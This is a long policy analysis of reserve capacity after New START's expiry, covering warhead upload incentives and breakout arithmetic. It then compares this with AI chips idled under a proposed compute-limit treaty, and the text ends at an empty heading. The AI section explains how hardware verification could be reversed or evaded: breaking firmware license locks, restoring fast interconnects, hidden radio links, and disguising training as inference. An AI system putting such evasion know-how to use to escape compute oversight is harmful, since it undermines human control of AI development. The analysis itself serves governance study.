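While New START was in force, each side's stored warheads gave the other a reason to stay in the treaty. If Russia had left to load more warheads, the United States could have done the same, and Russia would have spent money on a lead it could not keep. Once the limits end, the same reserves can give each government a reason to load more warheads. Each knows that the other can now do so legally and without notice, and that whoever starts second will be behind for a time. A government that would prefer nobody to upload may still go first if it suspects that its rival is about to.

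How strong a suspicion it needs depends on how bad it would be to come second. Let *p* be the chance that the rival is about to upload, *C* the harm of coming second, and *R* the cost of going first, including the money and the rival's reaction. Going first makes sense if

p × C > R

If *C* is four times *R*, the government should upload once it thinks *p*, the chance that its rival will upload, is above 25 percent. If *C* is smaller than *R*, it should wait even when it is sure the rival will upload, because *p* cannot exceed 1. The decision therefore depends heavily on what a rival could do with a head start.

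### The size of a head start

A rough formula for what the first mover gains is

temporary lead = reloading rate × delay before the rival responds

The delay includes the time the rival needs to notice, decide and get its first warheads out of storage.

Take two invented countries, A and B, with 1,550 deployed warheads each. Both have room for 600 more on their missiles and 600 suitable warheads in storage, and both can load 50 a month. A starts without announcing it. B notices after two months and needs two more to decide and prepare, so A's lead reaches

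50 × 4 = 200

| Months after A starts | A's deployed warheads | B's deployed warheads | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,550 | 1,550 | 0 |
| 4 | 1,750 | 1,550 | 200 |
| 12 | 2,150 | 1,950 | 200 |
| 16 | 2,150 | 2,150 | 0 |

Country A is never more than 13 percent ahead. After 16 months the lead is gone, and each country has deployed 600 more warheads and has none left in reserve.

The lead lasts longer if the two countries are unequal. If B could load only 25 warheads a month, it would be 400 behind when A finished loading and would need another 16 months to catch up. If B had only 300 warheads in storage, it would stay 300 behind until it made more. By the FAS researchers' estimates, Russia is in this last position because it has less than half the upload potential of the United States.

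The delay also depends on the rate, because a rival will notice a fast reload sooner. If A added only five warheads a month during normal maintenance and B noticed nothing for three years, A would gain 180 warheads, almost as many as it would by rushing.

Uncertainty about a rival's arsenal can have much the same effect as a real lead. Michael Elliott, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START negotiations, expects the range of intelligence estimates to widen without inspections. Commanders will then "probably ask for more stuff", he says in *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026), a set of interviews by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. NTI's *The End of New START* likewise warns that the loss of shared data encourages worst-case planning. If country B knows only that country A has between 1,550 and 1,750 warheads, a cautious planner in B will prepare for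 1,750, even if A has added none.

### When a lead would matter

Extra warheads do not help an attacker find a submarine at sea. American submarines spend about 11 weeks at sea for every five in port, so at any time roughly

970 × 11/16 ≈ 670

of the estimated 970 warheads on deployed Tridents are out of reach. A Russian lead of 200 would not change that number, and neither would a lead of 1,000. The Pentagon's 2012 finding that a much larger Russian force would gain little from a surprise attack depended on the same point. If the only purpose of the American force is to be able to retaliate, *C* is small and the United States has little reason to hurry.

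Russia has less of this protection because it has fewer warheads on submarines and relies more on land-based missiles, in silos and on trucks. An American lead would therefore probably worry Moscow more than a Russian lead should worry Washington. Missile defenses add to the worry, because they would need to stop only the missiles that survived a first strike. The United States is planning a national missile defense called Golden Dome, which Admiral Charles Richard, a former head of U.S. Strategic Command, endorsed at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on 3 February 2026.

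A lead would also matter more if a new sensor made submarines easy to find, or if allies and rivals judged a country's strength by its warhead count, whatever the extra warheads' military value. The same is true if a country wanted to be able to destroy its enemies' weapons as well as retaliate, since that takes more warheads.

Reloading anything other than bombers is a poor way to prepare for war within days. Submarines have to come into port, where an enemy can hit them, and each ICBM goes off alert while a crew works on it. A country that reloaded its missiles in a hurry would temporarily have fewer of them ready or safe.

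### Why a fuller silo is a better target

An attacker would use about two warheads on each silo, so whether it destroys more warheads than it uses depends on how many the missile inside carries.

| Target | Warheads used | Warheads destroyed | Destroyed per warhead used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 silos with one warhead each | 800 | 400 | 0.5 |
| 200 silos with three warheads each | 400 | 600 | 1.5 |

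The first row describes today's American ICBM force and assumes that every attack succeeds. Russia would have to use most of the roughly 892 warheads on its own ICBMs to destroy half as many American warheads. The second row describes the 200 missiles that FAS thinks could carry three warheads each. If the Air Force loaded all three on each missile, Russia could destroy 600 American warheads with 400 of its own by attacking only those 200 silos.

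The president would also have a stronger reason to launch those missiles before they were hit, based on a warning that might be false. New START barred each side from interfering with the satellites and other sensors the other used to monitor it. According to CFR, this also gave both governments confidence that nobody was attacking their early-warning systems. If a warning satellite now stops working, analysts may suspect that an attack has begun.

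Neither point makes a first strike sensible while several hundred warheads are at sea, but both are good reasons to fill submarine missiles before silo missiles. The drawback is that a submarine with 20 full missiles puts 160 warheads in one place whenever it is in port.

### The case for uploading

In October 2023 the Strategic Posture Commission, a bipartisan panel created by Congress, recommended that the United States urgently prepare to upload "some or all" of its hedge warheads. This leaves the decision to upload for later. Billingslea (2025), a member of the commission, repeated the advice to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in December 2025 and noted that every recommendation had been unanimous.

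The main argument for uploading is that the United States now has two large nuclear rivals. New START's negotiators assumed that only Russia had an arsenal of comparable size. China had about 200 warheads some years ago and more than 600 by 2024, and the Pentagon expects it to have over 1,000 by 2030, according to *Expiration of New START Offers Chance for U.S. To Revamp Nuclear Posture* (2026), a brief by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank.

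Richard told the Senate Armed Services Committee that at Strategic Command he always had to deter all opponents at once. He fears that Russia or China might attack while the United States is fighting the other, or that the two might coordinate. A warhead fired at Russia could not also deter China, so a force large enough to deter either country alone may be too small to deter both.

The Chinese missile fields show how quickly the requirement can grow. If American planners wanted two warheads for each of 200 new silos, they would need 400, more than a quarter of what New START allowed. Under the treaty, they would have had to reassign those warheads from targets in Russia. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told CFR that he favors a "modest" upload because the number of targets in China is growing.

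Richard wanted the United States to start immediately by adding warheads to its ICBMs and reopening the four disabled tubes on each submarine. Both steps would use weapons the country already has, while new missiles, submarines and bombers will arrive slowly. He opposed keeping New START's limits for another year without inspections because he thought they would prevent the United States from responding to China and restrict it more than they restricted Russia.

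Tim Morrison, who worked on the first Trump administration's National Security Council, told the same hearing that keeping the limits would also give away leverage. Russia wants to restrict American long-range forces, he argued, and would have no reason to discuss its shorter-range weapons if it could get those restrictions without giving anything in return. Morrison cited a claim by former secretary of state Mike Pompeo that New START's limits covered 92 percent of the American arsenal but only 45 percent of Russia's.

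He also argued that a treaty is of little use unless its parties can respond to a violation. The United States opened the Rocky Flats plant in the early 1950s and was making plutonium pits there in less than two years, but its present factories cannot do anything similar. This is a strong argument for keeping a reserve but a weaker one for loading it onto missiles, because warheads that are already loaded cannot serve as the response to a later violation.

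The Foundation for Defense of Democracies is more cautious than Richard. In its brief, it calls New START "increasingly obsolete" and says the United States should adjust its nuclear forces before accepting new limits. It does not recommend a number of warheads, and first wants a full review of whether the current force can deter Russia and China.

### The case for keeping the limits

Rose Gottemoeller, who had also served on the 2023 commission, testified at the same hearing as Richard and Morrison. She wanted the United States to accept Russia's offer to keep New START's limits for one more year. In her written testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee, she warned that the country might otherwise have to deal with China's buildup and "a rapid Russian upload campaign" at the same time.

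She took this warning from the commission's report, which cited the substantial room for more warheads that Russia's new ICBMs and submarine missiles had added, and the spare capacity in its warhead factories. She said the United States could spend the year planning its own upload while the limits held Russia back.

Gottemoeller also pointed out that New START's bomber rule would have let the United States load more bombs and cruise missiles without exceeding the limits. The United States could therefore still have carried out the quickest part of an upload at any point in the year.

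The extra year would still have held back the Navy, which could probably have reloaded most of its submarines in that time, adding several hundred warheads. The delay would have mattered much less for the ICBMs, since much of the first year would have gone to preparation anyway.

In the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, argues more broadly that the existing American force is "largely invulnerable" and more than sufficient to deter an attack by anyone, and that Russia and China would respond to a larger one. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists made a similar argument in 2013. By the federation's estimates, Russia could add about 800 warheads in response.

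Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser, told CFR that she does not understand how the United States could increase its forces without Russia and China doing the same, which would leave it "back with the same problem". The same thing happens to A in the example above, which leads for a year or so, after which both sides have larger forces and no reserves.

The loss of the reserve gets too little attention in this debate. If the United States uploaded all its stored warheads, as the commission's wording would allow, it would have none in reserve to replace a warhead type that failed.

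### How many targets, how fast, and what China would do

Richard and Kimball disagree most deeply about what the force is for. If its job is to guarantee retaliation, the warheads at sea provide much of that guarantee, and new Chinese silos add little to the number needed. If it must also be able to destroy those silos, it needs perhaps two more warheads for each one China builds. Destroying a silo helps only if the missile is still inside, so a plan to target hundreds of them works best for the side that shoots first. The government keeps its target lists secret, so outsiders cannot tell how many warheads current policy requires.

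Both camps say that Russia could expand its forces faster than the United States, but they draw opposite conclusions. Gottemoeller wants to keep Russia from "sprinting away from us". Breaking Defense (2026) reports her saying that Russia's military can take warheads out of storage and mount them "very rapidly". Morrison thinks that because the United States is slower, any treaty is unenforceable until it has rebuilt its factories. He quoted General Anthony Cotton's testimony that Russia produces hundreds of warheads a year.

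The public estimates do not fit a Russian sprint very well. By those estimates, Russia could add about 424 warheads to its missiles, compared with 1,350 for the United States, so it would run out of room first. The commission may have had better information about how much Russia's new missiles can carry, and Schneider has long argued that they can carry far more than FAS assumes. But on the public evidence, Russia's advantage is in making new warheads, which would take years to matter. Some of the hundreds it makes each year must replace old ones.

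The United States would not move very quickly either. CFR cites estimates that it could add about 1,900 warheads "within a decade", a much longer timeline than Payne and Schneider suggested for missiles.

Kimball expects China to take countermeasures, while Richard told senators that he did not know how China could be moving much faster than it already was. China's recent growth supports Richard's view, since its arsenal roughly tripled while New START held American deployments steady. American restraint did not prevent that buildup, but an American upload could still have an effect. Senator Jack Reed said at the hearing that China was seeking parity with the United States and Russia. If he is right, uploading would raise the level China is aiming for, from about 1,670 deployed American warheads to as many as 3,525.

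Gottemoeller thinks there is time to find out. She put the Chinese arsenal at about 600 warheads and the Russian and American arsenals at about 4,000 each, and cited a Pentagon projection that China would have around 1,500 by 2035. Richard, who trusts such projections less, had a rule at Strategic Command of doubling or tripling any intelligence estimate of Chinese numbers and cutting the estimated time by half or more. A government that plans this way will conclude much sooner that it has to upload. If China makes similar allowances for American secrecy, each side will react to a force larger than the real one.

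### The offer and the expiry

On 22 September 2025, Putin proposed that both countries keep observing New START's central limits for a year after it expired, but he did not offer to resume inspections. In October Trump said the proposal sounded like a good idea. But in January 2026 he told *The New York Times*, "If it expires, it expires", and said he would make a better agreement. The Russian foreign ministry confirmed on 4 February that it had received no formal answer, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026).

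The treaty expired the next day. That day, the news site Axios reported that American and Russian officials had met in Abu Dhabi and discussed an informal promise to keep the limits for six months while they negotiated. Putin's spokesman confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not. Lewis and Stein (2026), in the arms control podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, described the promise as a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic.

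The two governments probably never concluded such a deal. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) quotes Christopher Yeaw, the State Department's assistant secretary for arms control, as saying on 17 February, "I know of no such agreement." Yeaw said the matter was still in the president's hands. According to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, American officials had denied the reports by September.

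The Washington Times (2026) reported that on 6 February Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno explained why the administration had let the limits lapse. He said that New START had failed to curb Russia's arsenal and left out China's. He added that the United States "retains non-deployed nuclear capacity" that it could use if the president ordered it. This reads as a warning to Russia and China, and perhaps as an attempt at the leverage Morrison had described three days earlier, but it did not announce a decision to upload.

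Russia responded on 11 February, when Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament that the country would stay within the central limits only as long as the United States did. He said he had reason to believe the Americans were in no hurry to exceed them.

The last published count of American warheads was 131 below the treaty's limit, so under Lavrov's promise the United States could add that many to its missiles without giving Russia a reason to respond. It has much less room to add launchers. In February 2018 it had 800 launchers and bombers, the most the treaty allowed. If the total is still close to that, reopening even a few submarine tubes would exceed the limit unless the military gave up launchers elsewhere. CFR expected the tubes to be one of the first things the American military would change.

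Congress was divided. Democrats in both chambers introduced resolutions asking the president to negotiate with Russia and not to increase the deployed arsenal, while two senior Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee offered to help the administration modernize its approach to arms control.

### Whether anyone has uploaded

As of early December 2026, neither government has announced an upload, and there is no public evidence that either country has added warheads to its missiles or bombers since New START expired. Dave DeCamp wrote in late September, in the article on the Kremlin's call for talks, that there was no sign of extra warheads or launchers on either side. His outlet, Antiwar.com, is small and campaigns against military buildups, but FAS researchers also thought in May that Russia appeared to have stayed below the old warhead limit.

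This does not prove that neither country has uploaded warheads, since a slow reload during routine maintenance could go unnoticed. If American or Russian intelligence had detected a faster one, its government might not have disclosed it.

American plans are also partly secret. The Pentagon's National Defense Strategy of January 2026 says only that the United States will "modernize and adapt" its nuclear forces. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had used nearly the same sentence in December, but he also promised to develop "additional options", a promise the published strategy dropped. A source told Andrea Stricker, who wrote the FDD brief, that a classified part of the strategy had reassessed nuclear policy. That part could include a decision to upload warheads or to wait.

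Neither government has visibly rushed to upload warheads in the ten months since the limits lapsed, which is mild evidence that neither greatly fears the other uploading first. It is too early to conclude more, because uploading the American ICBM force would take years and might still be at the planning stage.

The U.S. Air Force plans to replace all 450 Minuteman silos one for one when it builds the Sentinel, Hadley reports, although only 400 now hold missiles. The plan would leave room for 50 more missiles for decades, but the Air Force has not said that it will fill the extra silos.

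### Talks in the autumn and the summit in Shenzhen

The six months in the reported understanding would have ended on 5 August. An article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant that day, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good"), quoted a source who said that the two countries were not holding talks on the subject and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals. In late September the Kremlin was still saying that talks should have begun.

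The two governments also disagree about who should take part. The United States wants China in any new agreement. Russia replies that Britain and France would then also have to join, and China says that the two largest nuclear powers must make cuts first. Gottemoeller would avoid the problem by negotiating with Russia and China separately. Richard and Morrison want all three countries to negotiate together, partly because they think a deal with Russia alone would reduce the pressure on China.

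On 11 November the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led military alliance, expressed regret that nobody had taken up Putin's proposal, according to Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026). The statement came from Russia's side of the dispute, but it suggests Moscow had stopped expecting an American answer.

Eight days later Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Their joint statement promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and repeated the old formula that nobody can win a nuclear war or should fight one. It laid out no steps toward limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The presidents set no timetable. Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply, as The Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin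 release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

A dialogue on risks could still be useful without new limits. For example, it could lead the three countries to notify each other of major changes to their forces, which would give each less reason to assume the worst. Gottemoeller had recommended starting with missile launch notifications and better communication links with China, because Chinese experts seemed willing to discuss risks but not numbers.

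In a statement before the meeting, Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate, which may be a sign of movement on numbers. But Trump told Fox News that morning that when he asks the Chinese to stop building, they ask whether he will reduce his own arsenal by 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing". China has not confirmed this, and the figure may be approximate. The United States has about 1,930 warheads in storage, so a cut of that size, if it began with stored warheads, would eliminate the entire reserve and leave nothing to upload.

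## How AI chips could be held in reserve under a computing limit

A limit on AI training restricts what people do with chips, so a country can comply fully and still keep all its chips. In training, developers build a model by using thousands of chips to adjust billions of numbers inside it. The same chips can then run the finished model for its users, which is called inference. Chips that a country keeps off, slowed or restricted under an agreement are *reserve computing capacity*. If the restriction ends, the owner can use them for the training the agreement had banned.

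*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety group. The treaty's members, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.

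The draft measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Anyone with a cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it to a declared site or declare its current site. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work. Broken and surplus chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

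Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country breaking the agreement could move quickly because it would already have the chips. They accept this risk rather than have the chips destroyed because they think inspectors can monitor how countries use the chips.

| Form of reserve | What inspectors check | What restores full use |
|---|---|---|
| Chips switched off | Power, heat and activity at the site | Turning the power back on |
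| Chips slowed by an expired license | Licenses issued and signs of tampering | A new license or a broken lock |
| Chips with slow links between them | Cables, switches and hidden radios | Faster network equipment |
| Chips limited to existing models | The code they run or their pattern of power use | New rules or a broken lock |

### Chips switched off in a monitored building

Under the draft's Article VII, an operator must turn off its hardware if the coalition's technical body cannot be sure that the site is free of prohibited work. Inspectors, or another approved method, must then keep confirming that the hardware stays off. This could affect a large share of the world's chips at first. Scher and colleagues think current monitoring technology has too many security holes to use remotely, so chips would have to be either inspected on site or switched off.

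*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware and treats complete shutdown as the last resort. Shutdown would work even if every other check left some doubt, and an operator could cut power to a whole building from a single point. Koopmanschap and Barten value better monitoring largely because it would make shutdown unnecessary and an agreement easier for governments to accept.

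Shutdown is also the easiest restriction to verify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a catalogue of possible methods, estimates that it would take less than a year to introduce. The operator would disconnect the main and backup power supplies. Inspectors would measure the site's power draw, account for any generators, and perhaps use thermal images. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts when running, so it would be hard to restart unnoticed. Shutdown would also stop any other computers in the building, which is one reason to house AI chips separately.

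Reversing a shutdown may take little more than reconnecting the power. The host government controls the building, so inspectors could report a restart but probably could not prevent one. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option, in which the United States and China would install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips. A milder option would be to remove some of the power or network equipment, which the owner would have to replace before restarting the chips.

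### Chips slowed by an expired license

A chip can also be designed to need a license that is renewed regularly. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the license as a cryptographic key that unlocks a set amount of computation. Once the chip has used up that amount, it stops or slows down until the operator obtains a new key. In a RAND design cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a chip without a valid license runs at 1 percent of its normal performance. Intel already sells a product that unlocks chip features in a similar way.

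Withholding a license is more reliable than sending a command to stop. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that the owner controls which messages reach the chip and could block the command. But a chip that needs a new license will stop or slow down if it doesn't receive one.

Whether slowing chips to 1 percent of full speed is enough depends on the computing limit. A million chips slowed this much can do as much work as 10,000 at full speed. If each full-speed chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, as the draft assumes, the slowed chips would need more than three years for a run of 10²⁷ operations. But they could exceed the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours. Enforcing a limit that low would require stopping the chips completely or running them far below 1 percent of full speed.

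Unused licenses are a reserve too. The amount of computing an owner can do before needing new ones is

remaining work = number of chips × operations left on each license

If a million chips each have a license for 30 days at full speed, they can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁷ operations even if the issuer refuses every renewal. Keeping the total below 10²⁴ would limit each license to about 17 minutes at full speed, while a limit of 10²⁷ would allow nearly 12 days.

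Who issues the licenses also matters. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* mentions a system in which any one of several governments could approve a chip's use. This would keep a rival from shutting down a country's chips, but a government that left the agreement could go on licensing its own. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a system in which chips start a large training run only after every party has approved it. This would prevent a country from restoring its own chips, but each government would have to accept a foreign veto over its computers.

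Koopmanschap and Barten found firmware licenses in three of the eight proposals, including *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a "Compute Pause Button" to block training above a set threshold. Firmware is the built-in software that controls a chip, and a state may be able to alter it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) acknowledges that such measures are not meant to provide perfect security. Scher and colleagues add that owners could decline to install the new firmware.

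Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that better locks, able to resist a capable state, would take two to five years to develop, and they had seen no significant progress since. The estimate assumes that the state fears getting caught. It does not cover how long the locks would last against a government that had openly left the agreement and could try to break them without hiding it.

### Chips with slow links between them

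To train a large model, thousands of chips must keep exchanging the corrections they calculate. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, and little more than text needs to pass in and out of the group. Scher and Thiergart would use this difference to block training by grouping chips into "pods" of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods.

Scher and Thiergart base their example on Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion adjustable numbers. In ordinary training, each pod would send and receive about 812 gigabytes of corrections every 6.2 seconds. Newer methods need much less communication, so they assume that pods could exchange corrections 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold.

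| Use | Data passing each way between a pod and the outside |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 gigabytes per second |
| Training with the newer methods | 13.1 megabytes per second |
| Suggested limit | 0.125 megabytes per second |
| Running the finished model | At most about 0.085 megabytes per second |

The suggested limit would slow training across pods about 100-fold, even with the newer methods, while still letting users get text answers from each pod. It would probably block images and video. Scher and Thiergart offer these numbers as an illustration, and the limit would have to change as training methods improved.

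A much looser limit would not work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal to keep traffic outside a pod below one gigabyte per second, which began with a U.S. Commerce Department request for comment. That limit is about 76 times what Scher and Thiergart think the newer training methods need.

Inspectors could check the cables and switches without seeing the owner's code or models. They would also have to look for hidden radios, since a wireless link as fast as a 5G phone's could let a pod join a larger training run. Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

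The limit on link speed would be easy to reverse. Loading Llama 3.1 onto a pod at the suggested speed would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would allow fast connections occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. The fast equipment would therefore stay in the building, and a country could restore full speed by changing a switch or plugging in other cables. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that this gives governments "an easy out" if they leave a treaty. A limit built into the chips would last longer, but such chips do not yet exist.

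Limiting the links between pods also does not restrict the chips inside a pod. At the draft's assumed speed, 128 chips in one pod could perform 10²⁴ operations in 90 days on their own, but would need almost 250 years to perform 10²⁷. Slow links are therefore better suited to a high limit than to the one in the draft. They would also be less effective if developers used most of their computing to generate training material with models, because separate pods could do this independently.

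### Chips limited to existing models

The draft would let people keep using existing AI services such as ChatGPT. The chips running them would stay on, so inspectors would need to know that nobody was using them to train a new model.

One approach is to restrict what the chips can run. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes chips that need authorization to switch between training and inference. Scher and Thiergart describe a stricter version, in which the chips would run only code approved by an international authority, which would approve the exact code for running a particular model on a particular type of server.

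A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, could enforce such a list. It is a secure processor that is next to the AI chip and monitors or restricts what the chip does. Both sit inside an enclosure that can destroy the chip if somebody tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test a version for existing chips in less than two years, but they estimate two to five years for flexHEGs in general.

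Rival governments would also have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* that each side could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. Older chips without flexHEGs would need a separate register so that nobody could stockpile them in undeclared data centers.

Inspectors could also check a data center externally, without new chips. They would read the code while the data center ran an approved model, record the data center's power use and network traffic, and later watch for changes. Without such a record, an operator might be able to disguise training as inference by accepting a 20 percent loss of speed.

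This reserve could probably return to full use faster than any other, because the chips already have power, cooling and staff. If only software prevents training, the owner could resume it once the rules were changed or bypassed. FlexHEG rules are meant to be updatable, so the security of the update process matters as much as that of the enclosure.

Chips that are physically bad at training would leave a much smaller reserve. Scher and Thiergart think developing suitable chips would take one to four years. Some chips now sold for inference would not qualify, including Amazon's Inferentia, which engineers can adapt for training.

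Existing models might help a country advance even without new training. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, running existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That judgment becomes less reliable with each more capable model released before an agreement takes effect. If the permitted models can do AI research, inspectors would have to monitor what people use them for, which is much harder than detecting training.

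### How long a breakout would take

For a country that decides to use its reserve, a simple estimate is

breakout time = restart time + operations needed ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)

The draft's figure of 10¹⁵ useful operations per second assumes that an H100 calculates with 8-bit numbers and achieves half its theoretical speed. Scher and colleagues call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. For a run of 10²⁷ operations, the calculation alone takes

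100,000 chips: 10²⁷ ÷ (10⁵ × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

1,000,000 chips: 10²⁷ ÷ (10⁶ × 10¹⁵) = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days

A million chips is about 5 percent of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten report worldwide. The size of the run matters even more, and the proposals they compare set very different limits.

| Limit on a training run | Proposal | 100,000 chips | 1,000,000 chips |
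|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | Scher and colleagues | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10²⁵ operations | *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 28 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 10²⁷ operations | *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* | 116 days | 12 days |

A run that violated the draft's limit would end before any diplomatic process could respond. The draft gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The United States and China would both have to consent to a special inspection, and the host would then have another 24 hours to open the site.

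Scher and colleagues deliberately set their draft's limit below the level at which they expected models to be dangerous. A country would probably need a much larger training run to gain a decisive advantage, although nobody knows how large. The time needed for 10²⁷ operations is therefore a more useful measure of breakout than the time needed to exceed the limit.

The restart time is much less certain. The table below adds three guesses to the calculation time for 10²⁷ operations.

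| Chips | No delay | One-week restart | One-month restart | Three-month restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 116 days | 123 days | 146 days | 206 days |
| 1,000,000 | 12 days | 19 days | 42 days | 102 days |

With 100,000 chips, the calculation takes up most of the total time unless the restart is very slow. A million chips would finish the calculation sooner, so a one-month restart would take up more than two-thirds of the total time. Measures that delay a restart, such as removing equipment, would therefore matter most against the largest reserves.

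The restart itself has several parts:

- **Power:** By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, 100,000 H100s need about 100 megawatts and a million need about a gigawatt. Restoring this might take hours if the grid connection is still available, or many months if the utility has promised the electricity to other customers.
- **Cooling:** Operators would have to test pumps and chillers that had stood idle. A few days to a few weeks is a reasonable guess.
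- **Networking:** Changing a switch might take minutes. Replacing cables and equipment that inspectors had removed could take weeks or months.
- **Software and staff:** A government could keep its training code ready, but it might need time to reassemble a team and replace failed chips. This could take days after a short shutdown and months after a long one.

The power requirements are documented, but all these durations are guesses. Much of the work could be done at the same time, so the total time would depend more on the slowest part than on the sum of the durations. The calculation also assumes that a million chips can work together as efficiently as a smaller number can and that the run succeeds on the first attempt. If the chips achieved only half the assumed speed, the 12 days would become 23.

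Hidden chips, unlike those in reserve, would not need to be restarted. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A site with 10,000 could exceed the draft's limit in 28 hours but would need more than three years to perform 10²⁷ operations. For a run that large, a country would gain far more from its declared reserve than from hidden chips.

A country that left the draft agreement legally would have no reserve to use, because it would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender its large clusters or make them permanently inoperable. The breakout estimates apply to a country that ignored these terms and kept its chips. The other members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centers, but they would need enough warning to act.

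### A reserve that grows during a pause

If factories keep making chips during a pause, warning time shrinks. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country that halts AI development and a follower, six months behind, that secretly continues. The follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.74 months by month 24, because its chips have multiplied while the leader's models have stayed the same.

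Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months, which makes it 16 times as large after two years. The catch-up time falls by only about half, partly because 16 times the computing power makes research four times faster in the model. The follower also makes much of its early progress by learning from the leader, and more chips do not speed that up.

In Gan's main example, the agreement is worth its monitoring costs to both countries as long as catching up takes at least 6.89 months. That condition fails after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period to 31.8 months, while doubling it means the agreement is never worthwhile. These dates depend on assumed costs and benefits, so they are not forecasts, and they are less reliable than the finding that more chips leave less time to respond.

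The draft addresses this problem by allowing the United States and China to cap annual chip production. The cap would let countries replace old chips and expand modestly, but would prevent them from stockpiling chips before withdrawing. It would also slow or stop the growth in computing that shortens the warning time in Gan's model.

Better training methods have the same effect as more chips. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year, and their draft would restrict research that continues this trend. Without such restrictions, a model that now takes 10²⁷ operations to train would take about a ninth as many in two years. If computing capacity also grew as Gan assumes, a reserve of 100,000 chips would become 1.6 million, and training would take 19 hours instead of 116 days. Almost all the warning would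 then have to come from the time needed to restart the chips.

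## Where the comparison between stored warheads and idle chips holds and fails

A country that idles AI chips under an agreement is in much the same position as one that takes warheads off its missiles. Each has obeyed its limit but still owns the equipment needed to exceed it. The two kinds of reserve differ in what they cost to keep and in how much a government could gain from a short violation.

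### What warheads and chips have in common

The owner of either reserve can bring it back into use faster than it could build the same capacity from scratch. The United States could probably reload its submarines with stored warheads in about six months, but it can make very few new ones. Operators might restart idle chips in days or months. New data centers take longer to build, and the wait is growing, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*.

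Rivals therefore watch each other's capacity as well as conduct. Russian officials complain about America's "return potential" even while the warheads stay in storage. Daniel Kokotajlo has the same concern about chips. He co-wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development under a program called Plan A. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he warns that if such a deal failed, the two countries would resume their race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. So Plan A would have them destroy the data centers built since the deal.

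Both kinds of agreement can also lapse. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, treats START and New START as the clearest precedent. It concludes that governments should get what they want from an AI slowdown within a decade or two, before the deal collapses.

The incentive to move first may be stronger with chips. If coming second would do a government four times as much harm as going first, it should act once it sees a 25 percent chance that its rival is about to. If a secret training run could produce a decisive lead, and coming second would do 50 times as much harm as going first, the threshold falls to 2 percent. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026) describes the danger that a country that fears a rival's secret project may start its own to avoid being crushed.

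### What idle chips cost their owners

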